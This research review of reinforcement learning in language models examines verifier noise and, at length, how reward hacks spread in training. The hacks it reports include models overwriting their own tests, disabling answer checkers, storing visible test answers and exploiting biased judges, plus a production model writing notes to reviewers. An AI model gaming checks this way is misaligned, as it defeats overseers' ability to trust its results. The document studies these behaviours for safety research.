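No combination can count as new under the nonzero-probability test. The sampling test is more useful here because the sharpening view concerns what the base model could already sample. By that test, the artificial language and the logic circuits provide examples of new behavior.

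Under the test based on parts, most new combinations count as latent if joining them takes only modest training. But "latent" then covers much of what people ordinarily call learning. Someone who knows every rule of algebra may still have to learn how to solve a new type of equation. If defenders of the sharpening view treat every such case as elicitation, they are no longer claiming that the base model could have produced the solution, only that it had the necessary parts.

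The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 were new, so the models could not have copied them, but this does not show that reinforcement learning gave the models an ability their base models lacked. A system that generates a huge number of attempts and checks each one could find a proof that its base model would produce only very rarely. Alternatively, reinforcement learning might have taught the system methods that no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would have found. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to sample the base model on the same problems and know how the developers trained the final system and how much searching it did. The companies behind the leading systems have not published their base models or enough detail about the training and search to make that comparison.

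## Does latent ability explain why training tolerates noisy rewards?

Training often succeeds even when the verifier makes mistakes. On the sharpening view, this could be because the model already has the ability it needs, so a rough signal is enough to bring it out. A simpler explanation is that random mistakes in the reward largely average out, which applies to any model that sometimes answers correctly. Latent ability is then needed to explain only the tolerance that averaging doesn't.

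### Why random errors mostly slow training down

Suppose a verifier rejects correct answers at rate a and accepts wrong ones at rate b, and its errors depend on nothing else about the output. A correct answer then earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b, so the expected reward gap is

gap = (1 − a) − b = 1 − a − b

With a perfect verifier, the gap between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers is 1. If the error rates a and b are both 0.2, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2, so the gap is 0.6. The gap stays positive as long as a + b is below 1. At 1, the reward carries no information about correctness, and above 1, wrong answers earn more on average.

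A plain policy gradient changes the log-odds of a correct answer in proportion to this gap. With a = b = 0.2, the model learns at 60 percent of the usual speed, so it needs about 1.7 times as many steps to reach the same success rate. It still moves toward correct answers because they receive more reward on average. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe this as noise changing the speed of learning but not the final result.

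GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so noise slows learning more when correct answers are rare. If the model succeeds 1 percent of the time, rewards from a perfect verifier have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The noisy verifier passes 20.6 percent of rollouts, which raises the standard deviation to 0.40. GRPO therefore divides a smaller gap by a larger standard deviation. The table shows learning speed with a = b = 0.2 as a share of the speed with a perfect verifier.

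| Current success rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 60% | 41% | 46% |
| 1% | 60% | 15% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 5% | 36% |

Rad and colleagues estimate that halving the gap doubles the training needed. That is right for the plain method, but when the model rarely succeeds, halving the gap more than doubles the training GRPO needs.

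If training penalizes moving away from the base model, noise also changes where training ends up. At the penalized optimum, the log-odds of success rise by the gap divided by β. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a gap of 0.6 would raise the success rate from 0.0009 to only 27 percent, instead of 95 percent. With β = 0.001, the smaller gap would make a negligible difference.

### Experiments with random errors

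Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the verifier's verdicts. They used GRPO without a penalty and did five 1,410-step runs in each setting. The model solved about 12.8 percent of the test problems before training.

| Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
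| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The improvement shrank roughly in line with the gap, as expected if noise slows learning and every run stops at the same step. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would catch up. At a gap of 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards helps explain this, because false acceptances raise the standard deviation much more when most answers are wrong.

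The collapse in the last row is much worse than the theory predicts, since a gap of −0.1 should push the model in the wrong direction at only about a tenth of the normal speed. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses automatically received zero reward because they grew too long, which would have made the true gap more negative.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found much smaller losses when they trained Qwen3-8B on simple Python problems. Their main experiment inverted the test results for whole groups of rollouts. With clean rewards, the model's score, based mainly on the share of tests passed, rose from 49 to 89 percent. Inverting up to 20 percent of groups lowered the final score by less than one point, and inverting 30 percent lowered it by about two. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and at 20 percent noise the 95 percent confidence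 interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting the rewards of a whole group reverses every advantage in it but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. At a noise rate of 20 percent, the average update is therefore 60 percent of normal, however rarely the model succeeds. Flipping the rewards of individual rollouts shrinks the average reward gap between correct and incorrect rollouts by the same amount, but it also changes the standard deviation. At a noise rate of 10 percent, individual flips lowered the best score by 3.6 points, while whole-group inversions lowered it by 0.9. This fits the theory, although the team made only two runs with individual flips.

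The experiment may also overstate how well the model learned to program from noisy rewards. Many early responses ran out of space before they were complete, so part of the 40-point gain probably came from learning to finish them. The model had a reliable signal for that, because the noise never inverted the penalty for responses without a code block.

According to the theory, training can tolerate the error rates of some real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was 0.90. A language model acting as the verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, for a gap of 0.50.

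But real errors often depend on the output. Gupta and Joshi also cite a comparison in which judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a model worse than when it started, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. If half the answers are correct, 81 percent accuracy implies a gap of 0.62, so independent errors would only have slowed the model's improvement.

### When the answer key is wrong

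An incorrect answer key produces a different kind of noise, because it rewards the same wrong answer every time the question appears. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that such a label can mislead the model only if the model sometimes gives that answer. Otherwise every rollout fails and the model learns nothing from the question.

The same calculation shows how much of the key can be wrong. Let g be the share of questions with wrong labels, and m the chance that a wrong response to one of them matches its label. Averaged over all questions, and assuming equal success rates on each, the verifier rejects correct answers at rate g and accepts wrong ones at rate g × m:

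gap = 1 − g − g × m

If the model's mistakes are scattered and m is 0.3, the gap stays positive until 77 percent of the labels are wrong. If the model always makes the same mistake, m is 1 and the limit is 50 percent. Training can therefore tolerate mostly wrong labels even if the model has no special latent ability.

However, this averaging works across questions only if the model learns methods that carry over between them. A model that memorizes a separate answer for each question will learn the wrong answers too. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* found signs of carry-over when half the labels were wrong. Qwen3-4B-Base at first improved about equally on correctly and incorrectly labeled questions, but later fell behind on the mislabeled ones.

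Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B after replacing correct labels with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Average accuracy on mathematics was 1.5 points lower than with clean training when 10 percent of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Five modified training algorithms, including one designed to correct for noise, did not reliably help when half the labels were wrong.

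Zhu and Kang also found that earlier work had overstated the model's tolerance for noise. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with the same model, training on supposedly incorrect labels lowered the MATH-500 score by only 5 points. Zhu and Kang checked those labels and removed 16.4 percent of the data, mostly because the labels were actually correct. Training on the remaining data lowered the score by 9 points. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the removed data had made the harm from incorrect labels look about 4 points smaller.

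Human errors were just as harmful, even to large models. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Training on the original examples instead of the corrected ones lowered the scores of five models, which had between 32 and 685 billion parameters, by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

### Do stronger starting models tolerate more noise?

A model that is usually right receives fewer misleading rewards. With a = b = 0.2, a model that answers correctly 80 percent of the time earns 94 percent of its rewards for correct answers, while a model that is right 10 percent of the time earns only 31 percent of its rewards that way. Both models learn in the right direction on average, but the weaker one must average over many more false rewards.

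Models respond differently to the same kind of noise. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues (2025) that inverted the rewards for a share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with 40 percent of questions inverted, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent, even though the remaining gap of 0.4 between the reward rates for correct and wrong answers should only have slowed its learning. Plesner and colleagues found that 10 percent noise lowered the same Llama model's best programming score by only 0.7 points, about as much as it lowered Qwen3-8B's, though they made just one noisy run with Llama.

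Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and computer-generated graph puzzles, using GRPO for 496 steps. For a chosen share of the questions, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer.

| Starting model and task | 30% wrong labels | 50% wrong labels | 70% wrong labels |
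|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics and science | Close to clean training in most cases | Keeps its gains | Keeps its gains |
| Qwen, graph puzzles | Close to clean training in most cases | Degrades | Degrades |
| Llama, mathematics and science | Close to clean training in most cases | Degrades | Degrades |

Llama struggled even though it could sometimes solve its training problems. For each model, Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, and they balanced the selection across levels of difficulty. Every model therefore had the latent ability to solve its training problems, and success rates were roughly similar across models, so the differences between them must have come from something else.

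Rahman and colleagues argue that the important difference is whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. According to a language-model judge, Llama's reasoning supported its correct mathematics answers much less often than Qwen's did. Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing answers. The measurements of reasoning are less reliable than the training results because they cover only 16 responses to each of eight problems at each checkpoint.

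The same models struggled when the signal was weak in other ways. With only eight training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's reward kept rising for about 300 steps, by which point the model had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward within 55 steps and had gained only 10.8 points. The team also replaced the answer key with proxy rewards based on the model's own outputs. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer helped only models specialized in mathematics, and rewarding confidence eventually made performance collapse in every setting.

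Rahman and colleagues tested whether earlier training could make Llama more tolerant of noisy rewards. They continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with written reasoning. Reinforcement learning with 70 percent wrong labels improved this model, while the standard instruction-tuned version stayed flat or got worse. With the same fine-tuning but no extra pretraining, the model did not improve meaningfully at this noise level. With the extra pretraining and fine-tuning on final solutions alone, it improved modestly. This is the best evidence that what a model learns before reinforcement learning affects how much noise it can tolerate.

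### Could familiar benchmarks explain the difference?

Qwen tolerated wrong labels best in mathematics and science, where it may have seen similar or identical test problems. On the computer-generated graph puzzles, its performance began to degrade when 50 percent of labels were wrong, as Llama's did in mathematics. Memorized test answers could explain this pattern, but so could mathematical reasoning skills learned in pretraining, where graph puzzles are less common.

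Other evidence suggests that contamination is not the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and concluded that tolerance of noisy rewards also depends on how well a model already suits the task. Both models improved on some suitable tasks even with random rewards, but neither gained much from spurious rewards on difficult logic puzzles. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the extra training also helped Llama on held-out science questions, although the reinforcement learning used only mathematics.

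### How much does each explanation cover?

Averaging explains why training can succeed at all with noisy rewards, and is probably enough to explain most of the tolerance to random errors of up to about 30 percent. At these rates, the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect answers remains at least 0.4, and most of the models tested lost little accuracy. Averaging also predicts the failures at 50 percent random errors, where the reward contains no information about correctness. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, even Qwen2.5-7B stopped learning when half the questions had inverted rewards.

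Latent ability helps explain why some models need so little reward signal. When rewards were inverted for 40 percent of questions, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers was only 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B scored less than 4 points below its result with accurate rewards. Its accuracy appeared to rise from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, but Karan and Du's power sampling had brought the same base model to about 71 percent without any reward. Part of the apparent gain probably came from learning to give answers in the expected form.

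Latent ability also better explains the differences between models at noise rates of 50 to 70 percent, if it means having methods that carry over to new problems. Being able to sample a correct answer is not enough, since Llama could do that on every training problem. It is less clear how much of Qwen's advantage comes from such methods and how much from familiarity with test problems.

Neither explanation accounts for the cases where noise did the most damage. Fairly accurate judges made a model worse, and human labeling errors lowered the scores of even very large models by up to 12 points. Here, the pattern of the errors matters more than their rate, especially if the model can learn to trigger them.

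## Do reward hacks spread fast because the model already had them?

If a verifier's errors follow a pattern, a model can earn reward by producing that pattern instead of doing the task. Such a hack can grow from fewer than one response in a thousand to most responses within 200 training steps. On the sharpening view, this happens because the model could already hack and the reward only made hacking common. The evidence partly supports this view, since models tend to hack sooner if they already do so occasionally or have seen examples. But some models that can hack when asked rarely do so in training, and the same starting model may begin hacking early or late depending on how researchers train it.

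### Rare hacks that took over

The clearest case is a programming environment in which the model can overwrite its own tests. Researchers gave Qwen3-4B medium and hard problems and told it the name of the function that would check its solution, but not that it could replace that function. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its responses. The researchers then trained it with GRPO for 200 steps of 256 rollouts each. In every run, hacks outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps.

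After training, the model hacked 79 percent of the test problems that had the loophole. It solved another 14 percent but still overwrote the tests. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0 percent, so training on programming alone did not produce the behavior.

At the starting rate, a hack would appear about once every four steps, so training had hacks to reinforce almost from the beginning. A short evaluation before training could still have missed the behavior, since 128 samples would include a hack only 11 percent of the time if the rate was the same on every problem.

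The team also removed every successful hack from the updates, using a detector that made no mistakes. Hacking still rose to 0.9 percent. Solutions that were correct but also overwrote the tests remained in the training data and became more common, which probably made hacking more likely.

Other experiments found similar growth from low starting rates. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rates of planted behaviors from between 0 and 0.2 percent to between 40 and 98 percent. On held-out inputs, the rates reached 13 to 30 percent.

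*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) counted how often a model broke required procedures when doing so increased its reward. On one set of tasks, training raised violations from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48. On nine other cases, the model committed no violations in 36 attempts before training and 32 in 36 afterward. The paper describes the second result as emergence, but with only 36 attempts, the violation rate before training could still have been as high as 8 percent. The paper also selected these cases because they had shown no violations, which makes the zero even less informative.

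### Planting a hack in earlier training

These before-and-after rates don't show that the early hacks caused the later ones. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether they did in *Countdown-Code* by changing what models saw before reinforcement learning. The models had to complete a program that solves the number game Countdown, and they could edit the file that checks the answer. Training rewarded any program that passed the check. The researchers separately recorded whether the program had solved the original problem.

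Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the game. The team then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, a common way to filter such data, and fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2 percent) had passed only because o4-mini cheated.

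The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked at first, but most learned to hack within 100 steps of GRPO. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the team studied most closely.

| Training before GRPO | Hacking after GRPO |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning on solutions | Did not learn to hack |
| Fine-tuning on solutions with 1.2% hacks | 96% |
| Fine-tuning on the same solutions with the hacks removed | Near 0% |

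This is strong evidence that earlier data can determine whether a hack spreads, because the last two rows differ only in those few examples. The model trained on the filtered data also solved the most problems without hacking, about 78 percent.

The planted examples may also affect which hack a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check, as some of o4-mini's solutions had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any examples, instead changed the problem to fit an answer it could compute. The two models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only reason for the difference.

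Planting hacks worked better in some models than in others. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. But Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80 percent after fine-tuning on a smaller set of 2,000 solutions in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. At 5 percent, this set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the larger one, so the share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Higher shares made hacking start sooner and, in Qwen2.5-3B, also raised the final rate from about 19 percent to roughly half.

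Reinforcement learning also made hacking more common on a different task. The team tested the models on HumanEval problems with some tests visible and others hidden, then used a language-model judge to identify hacks among the solutions that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacks made up 3 percent of these solutions before any of this training and 38 percent after fine-tuning and GRPO on Countdown. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was still 3 percent after fine-tuning but 17 percent after GRPO.

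On HumanEval, the models tailored their programs to the visible tests, a different hack from the one they had practiced. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made them more inclined to exploit checks in general, although the judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers.

### How often does the hack earn a reward?

A model may produce a hack often without earning anything from it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved mathematics problems, using other language models as verifiers. These judges sometimes accept responses that contain no mathematics, such as a bare claim that the answer is correct. The team tested 14 known patterns of this kind. Before each training run, they estimated how many rewards each pattern would initially earn:

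expected rewards per step = rollouts per step × share with the pattern × judge's acceptance rate

With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that appears in 4 percent of rollouts and passes 60 percent of the time earns about six rewards per step. A pattern that passes 90 percent of the time but appears in only 0.3 percent of rollouts earns fewer than one.

On its own, the model produced any of the 14 patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and it did not learn to hack in 300 steps of GRPO. The researchers therefore planted the patterns through fine-tuning, at rates of 0.3, 1.2 and 4 percent. One or more patterns then spread in 12 of 33 runs, meaning that successful hacks rose by at least 5 percentage points. That threshold is much lower than half of all rollouts.

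In all 12 runs, the pattern with the highest expected number of rewards spread first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in six runs, and the model's starting rate alone in only two. In six further runs, one planted pattern was more common at the start and the judge accepted another more often. The pattern with the highest expected number of rewards again spread first in all six.

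The growth equations predict this result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that a misbehavior's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its average advantage under the reward, predicted whether it would become more or less common, including when the developers changed the reward function.

Problem difficulty also mattered. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiment, hacks spread only on problems the model rarely solved. On those problems, an accepted hack was often the only success in its group, so GRPO gave it about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easier problems. But the hard and easy problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

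In several runs, the first pattern to spread later lost its lead to one that the judge accepted more often. The expected number of rewards at the start therefore predicts which hack spreads first, but not which one will be most common at the end.

In the main runs, no pattern spread if it began with fewer than about 1.9 expected rewards per step. That threshold does not hold for other kinds of training. In the test-overwriting environment, Qwen3-4B started with only about 0.23 hacks per step, yet hacks outnumbered correct solutions within 100 steps. The learning rate in that experiment was 70 times higher, but the two rates are hard to compare because the training methods differ.

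### Why the starting rate doesn't fix the timing

If a model's starting rate of hacking determined when hacking took over, runs that began with the same model would reach that point at about the same time. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tested this with 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. They recorded each run's hacking onset, the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. In 305 runs, the model could hack by replacing its tests, and in the other 20, by storing the answers to examples shown in the problem.

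Models with a higher starting rate sometimes reached onset much later than models with a lower one. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier finding, from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), that the starting rate helps predict when onset occurs. The two results are compatible because a rate can be predictive without determining the timing. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, also argues that researchers studying hacking should examine how training unfolds as well as how well they specify the reward.

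The order of the problems had a large effect on when hacking began. Deng and colleagues compared eight orderings of the same problems for the same starting model. Four were ordinary choices, such as a random order or easy problems first. The team designed the other four to delay hacking and selected them with a simulator. With the selected orderings, hacking began 96.6 percent later on average, or after almost twice as many steps. The starting model's hacking rate cannot explain this difference, because the model was the same for all eight orderings.

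Reward hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than under many of the other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the hard problems are left until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. This explanation is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' finding that hacks spread on hard problems, but Deng and colleagues did not test it separately.

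Sampling more rollouts per problem could also make reward hacking start earlier. The team increased the number from 16 to as many as 64 while keeping 16 problems per step, so each step had up to four times as many chances to produce a hack. The learning rate also mattered.

Even runs of the same recipe reached onset at different times. The team ran each of eight recipes ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The predictions were off by an average of 23.5 percent. The error was zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the team records the final step as the onset in such cases. Without that recipe, the average error would be about 27 percent.

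The simulator, SimHack, did better. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It estimates how the rollouts sampled at each step change those probabilities on the same problem and on others. After learning from ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for the 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3 percent. Its inputs include the model's starting rate of hacking on each problem, so those rates remain useful when combined with information about the training.

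The environment with visible examples gives the strongest reason not to predict which hacks will spread from their initial frequency alone. At first, most of the programs that passed only the examples were flawed attempts at a real solution. Programs that plainly stored the expected answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. This is probably because a flawed algorithm for one problem is little use on another, while storing the answers works on any problem with visible examples. Each reward for this hack could therefore make it more likely throughout the training set. In the simulator's estimates, problems that led to this kind of shortcut were among the most likely to spread hacking to other problems, which fits this explanation.

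### Models that can hack but rarely do

How often a model hacks during ordinary tasks measures its inclination to hack, but not whether it knows how. Researchers can test that knowledge by asking the model to look for a hack. The two measurements sometimes differ greatly.

The research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable check. Its paper *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to teach these hacks to Qwen3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning. The models learned the hacks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this measure overstated hacking, because it counted some genuine but faulty solutions that passed incomplete tests.

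The group then fine-tuned four models on examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35 percent of them. When the prompt did not ask, GPT-OSS-20B still used a hack in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5 percent. After fine-tuning, the two models were about equally able to find new hacks, but GPT-OSS-20B was much more inclined to use them.

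EleutherAI suggests that this difference is related to Qwen's slow learning in the earlier runs. The group had not yet trained GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show that hacks would spread faster in that model.

Qwen3 models sometimes learn to hack quickly, as they did in the test-overwriting experiments. They may have been faster there than in EleutherAI's experiments because every problem had the same loophole, whereas EleutherAI divided its problems among 26. Every successful hack reinforces the same behavior when there is only one loophole, but when there are many, a success with one helps with the others only if the model generalizes from one kind of hack to another. EleutherAI's fine-tuning results suggest that Qwen3 does this poorly unless asked. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the number of loopholes while keeping everything else the same.

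A judge with a known bias makes it easier to separate a model's ability from its inclination. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a language-model judge that gave extra reward for one of four irrelevant features: particular words, a certain format, kind wishes, or praise for the response itself. They tried each feature on two sets of tasks, making eight settings in total.

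When the prompt asked for them, the model produced the words, kind wishes and self-praise in at least 95 percent of attempts, and the format in 66 percent. But hacking took hold in only six of the eight settings, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. One of the two settings where it never took hold rewarded kind wishes, which the model produced 98.7 percent of the time when asked. The researchers suggest that kind wishes were too rare in responses to those tasks for the bonus to reinforce them.

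Features generally took hold earlier if they were already more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. The team measured this over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Ordinary training would make such a feature more common even without the bonus, so the hack would grow from a higher rate. With only six cases, this relationship is suggestive at best.

A behavior that training rarely samples can become less likely even when it would earn more reward than the common one. In the artificial task in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, an action that was better in certain situations but very rare at the start lost between a quarter and a half of its initial probability. The same could happen to a hack if honest attempts earn enough reward before training samples the hack.

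### Hacking in production training

Developers' own training runs are harder to interpret, partly because the companies rarely publish how often a model hacks at the start. In 2025, a team at Anthropic studied hacking in coding environments from the company's production training, but first gave the model information about possible hacks. The team either put the information in a prompt or continued the model's pretraining on a mixture in which 1 percent of the documents were synthetic texts containing it. The model learned to hack, but the experiment can't show how soon it would have done so without this information.

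*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gave four models knowledge of reward hacks in two ways, through prompts and through synthetic documents. In the first setup, the prompt described three hacks and either asked the model to use them, prohibited them, or took a position in between. All four models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. In the second setup, the models learned about the environment from synthetic documents, and the prompt did not mention hacking. All four models still learned to hack. For these models, knowing about the hacks was enough for hacking to emerge under that training, without an instruction to use them.

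Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a rare account of reward hacks that appeared unprompted in the training of a leading model. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of hacking. The model had started writing notes to a reviewer, even on tasks with no mention of one. It also earned a reward intended for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers.

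Anthropic attributes the notes to environments in which the prompt did mention a reviewer. The habit apparently spread from those tasks to others. The company resumed training from a version that it says had not yet learned the behavior, and changed the environments to keep the model from learning it again. This suggests that the behavior became noticeable during reinforcement learning, though the earlier version may sometimes have produced it. Anthropic does not report how often either habit occurred, so we cannot compare their growth with the hacking curves from the smaller experiments.

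The account also shows that a production run can contain many opportunities for hacking. In April, Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments for about a month because hacks and configuration errors were appearing faster than staff could fix them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, but that includes broken and misconfigured tasks, so the share with exploitable checks was lower. In a later post, Anthropic said that hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

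Anthropic also deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. The model developed a strong tendency to pursue high scores, including through harmful actions in simulated tests. Before this training, it misbehaved less. The experiment shows that rewarding hacks can considerably change a model's tendencies, but not whether the model had already learned the individual hacks.

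### Is latency necessary or sufficient?

Training can directly reinforce only what the model samples, so a hack can spread rapidly only if it is latent in a limited sense: the model must already produce it often enough for it to appear in rollouts early in the run. When Lyu and colleagues did not plant a hack, the model hacked so rarely that it would have needed more than 8,000 steps to collect as many rewards as the fastest-spreading pattern collected before it spread, even if the judge had accepted every hack.

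However, the hack does not have to appear in an evaluation before training. EleutherAI notes that very small hacking rates are hard to estimate because many texts can exploit the same check. Training can also indirectly make a rare hack more common, as it probably did when researchers removed successful hacks from the test-overwriting runs.

Some of the understanding behind a hack may develop during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked a model that began to hack steadily at about step 164. Before then, the model had begun to assess whether solutions were correct, then to predict what the check would reward, and finally to reason about how to exploit the difference between the two. It showed this understanding more often when asked directly than in its written reasoning. Better questions might have revealed the same understanding in the starting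 model, but the sequence is a reason not to assume that every hack is ready for use when training begins.

Reward hacks do not always spread just because the model already had them. Qwen3-4B could produce kind wishes almost every time when asked, but on one set of tasks it did not learn to exploit a judge that rewarded them. In *Countdown-Code*, Llama-3.1-8B was exposed to the same planted hacks as the other models but hardly hacked. Lyu and colleagues also found that a common pattern could fail to spread if the judge seldom accepted it or if honest answers usually earned the reward.

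Prior knowledge of a hack is therefore best seen as making rapid spread more likely. It matters most when it leads the model to try the hack under the training prompts, because GRPO can't reinforce a hack that the model produces only on request. Fine-tuning on a few examples can make the model inclined to try the hack, even if it still does so too rarely to notice. Once the hack appears in training samples, how much extra reward it earns and how many tasks it works on can matter more than how common it was at the start.

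## Can one account cover both noise tolerance and the spread of hacks?

Training may both tolerate random errors and spread hacks because it makes a behavior more common when that behavior earns more reward than the alternatives. On this account, the base model determines which behaviors are available, and the correlation between each behavior and the reward determines which one becomes more common. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the same two factors to predict a model's patterns of thinking: how likely a pattern was beforehand, and how far the behavior it produces causes training to reinforce it.

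### How errors change which behavior earns the most

When a verifier's errors are random, the reward gap for any behavior is

reward gap = (1 − a − b) × accuracy gap

where a and b are again the rates at which the verifier rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones, and the accuracy gap is how much more often responses are correct with the behavior than without it. As long as a + b is below 1, random errors shrink all the gaps by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. An exploitable flaw raises the reward for one particular behavior, so it can change the order.

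The table shows the average reward for three hypothetical behaviors. In the column for random errors, a and b are both 0.2. In the last column, the verifier is accurate except that it accepts the hack 90 percent of the time.

| Behavior | Accurate verifier | Random errors | Exploitable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working the problem out | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Guessing from similar problems | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
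| Hacking | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Whether an error is random or systematic depends on the behavior in question. A wrong answer key systematically favors one wrong answer to its question. But if the wrong labels follow no pattern, no general method produces them, and across many questions they act like random errors. Truly random errors favor no behavior on average, but a single training run can still drift toward one, as happened with coin-flip rewards.

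An unwanted behavior can also spread when the verifier makes no mistakes. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, the hints had almost no influence by the end of training. With four options, a hint that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a random guess, so following it brings no advantage.

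The paper tracks such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that an observer can score from the prompt and response alone, the equation is

change in average trait = covariance of (new probability ÷ old probability) and trait score

If no response has the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't grow. The equation is exact, but it requires the probabilities from after the update, so it can only explain a change afterward, not predict it. Because the equation would hold whatever behavior grew, researchers can test the claim that correlation with reward determines growth only if they measure that correlation beforehand.

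The team did this for 15 internal features of another Qwen model. Over 20 training steps, features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, those that correlated negatively became less active, and uncorrelated ones stayed near their initial levels. Most of the change happened within about five steps, and the initial correlation predicted the direction of the change better than its size.

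### Four combinations of behavior and error

The account makes different predictions for latent and absent behaviors. Here, a behavior is latent if it appears in the rollouts from roughly the first ten training steps, typically a few thousand samples, and absent if it does not.

| | Random errors | Systematic errors that reward the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Latent behavior | A correct method grows, but more slowly | A hack spreads quickly |
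| Absent behavior | A correct method doesn't grow until other updates make it more common | The flaw does no harm until something makes the hack more common |

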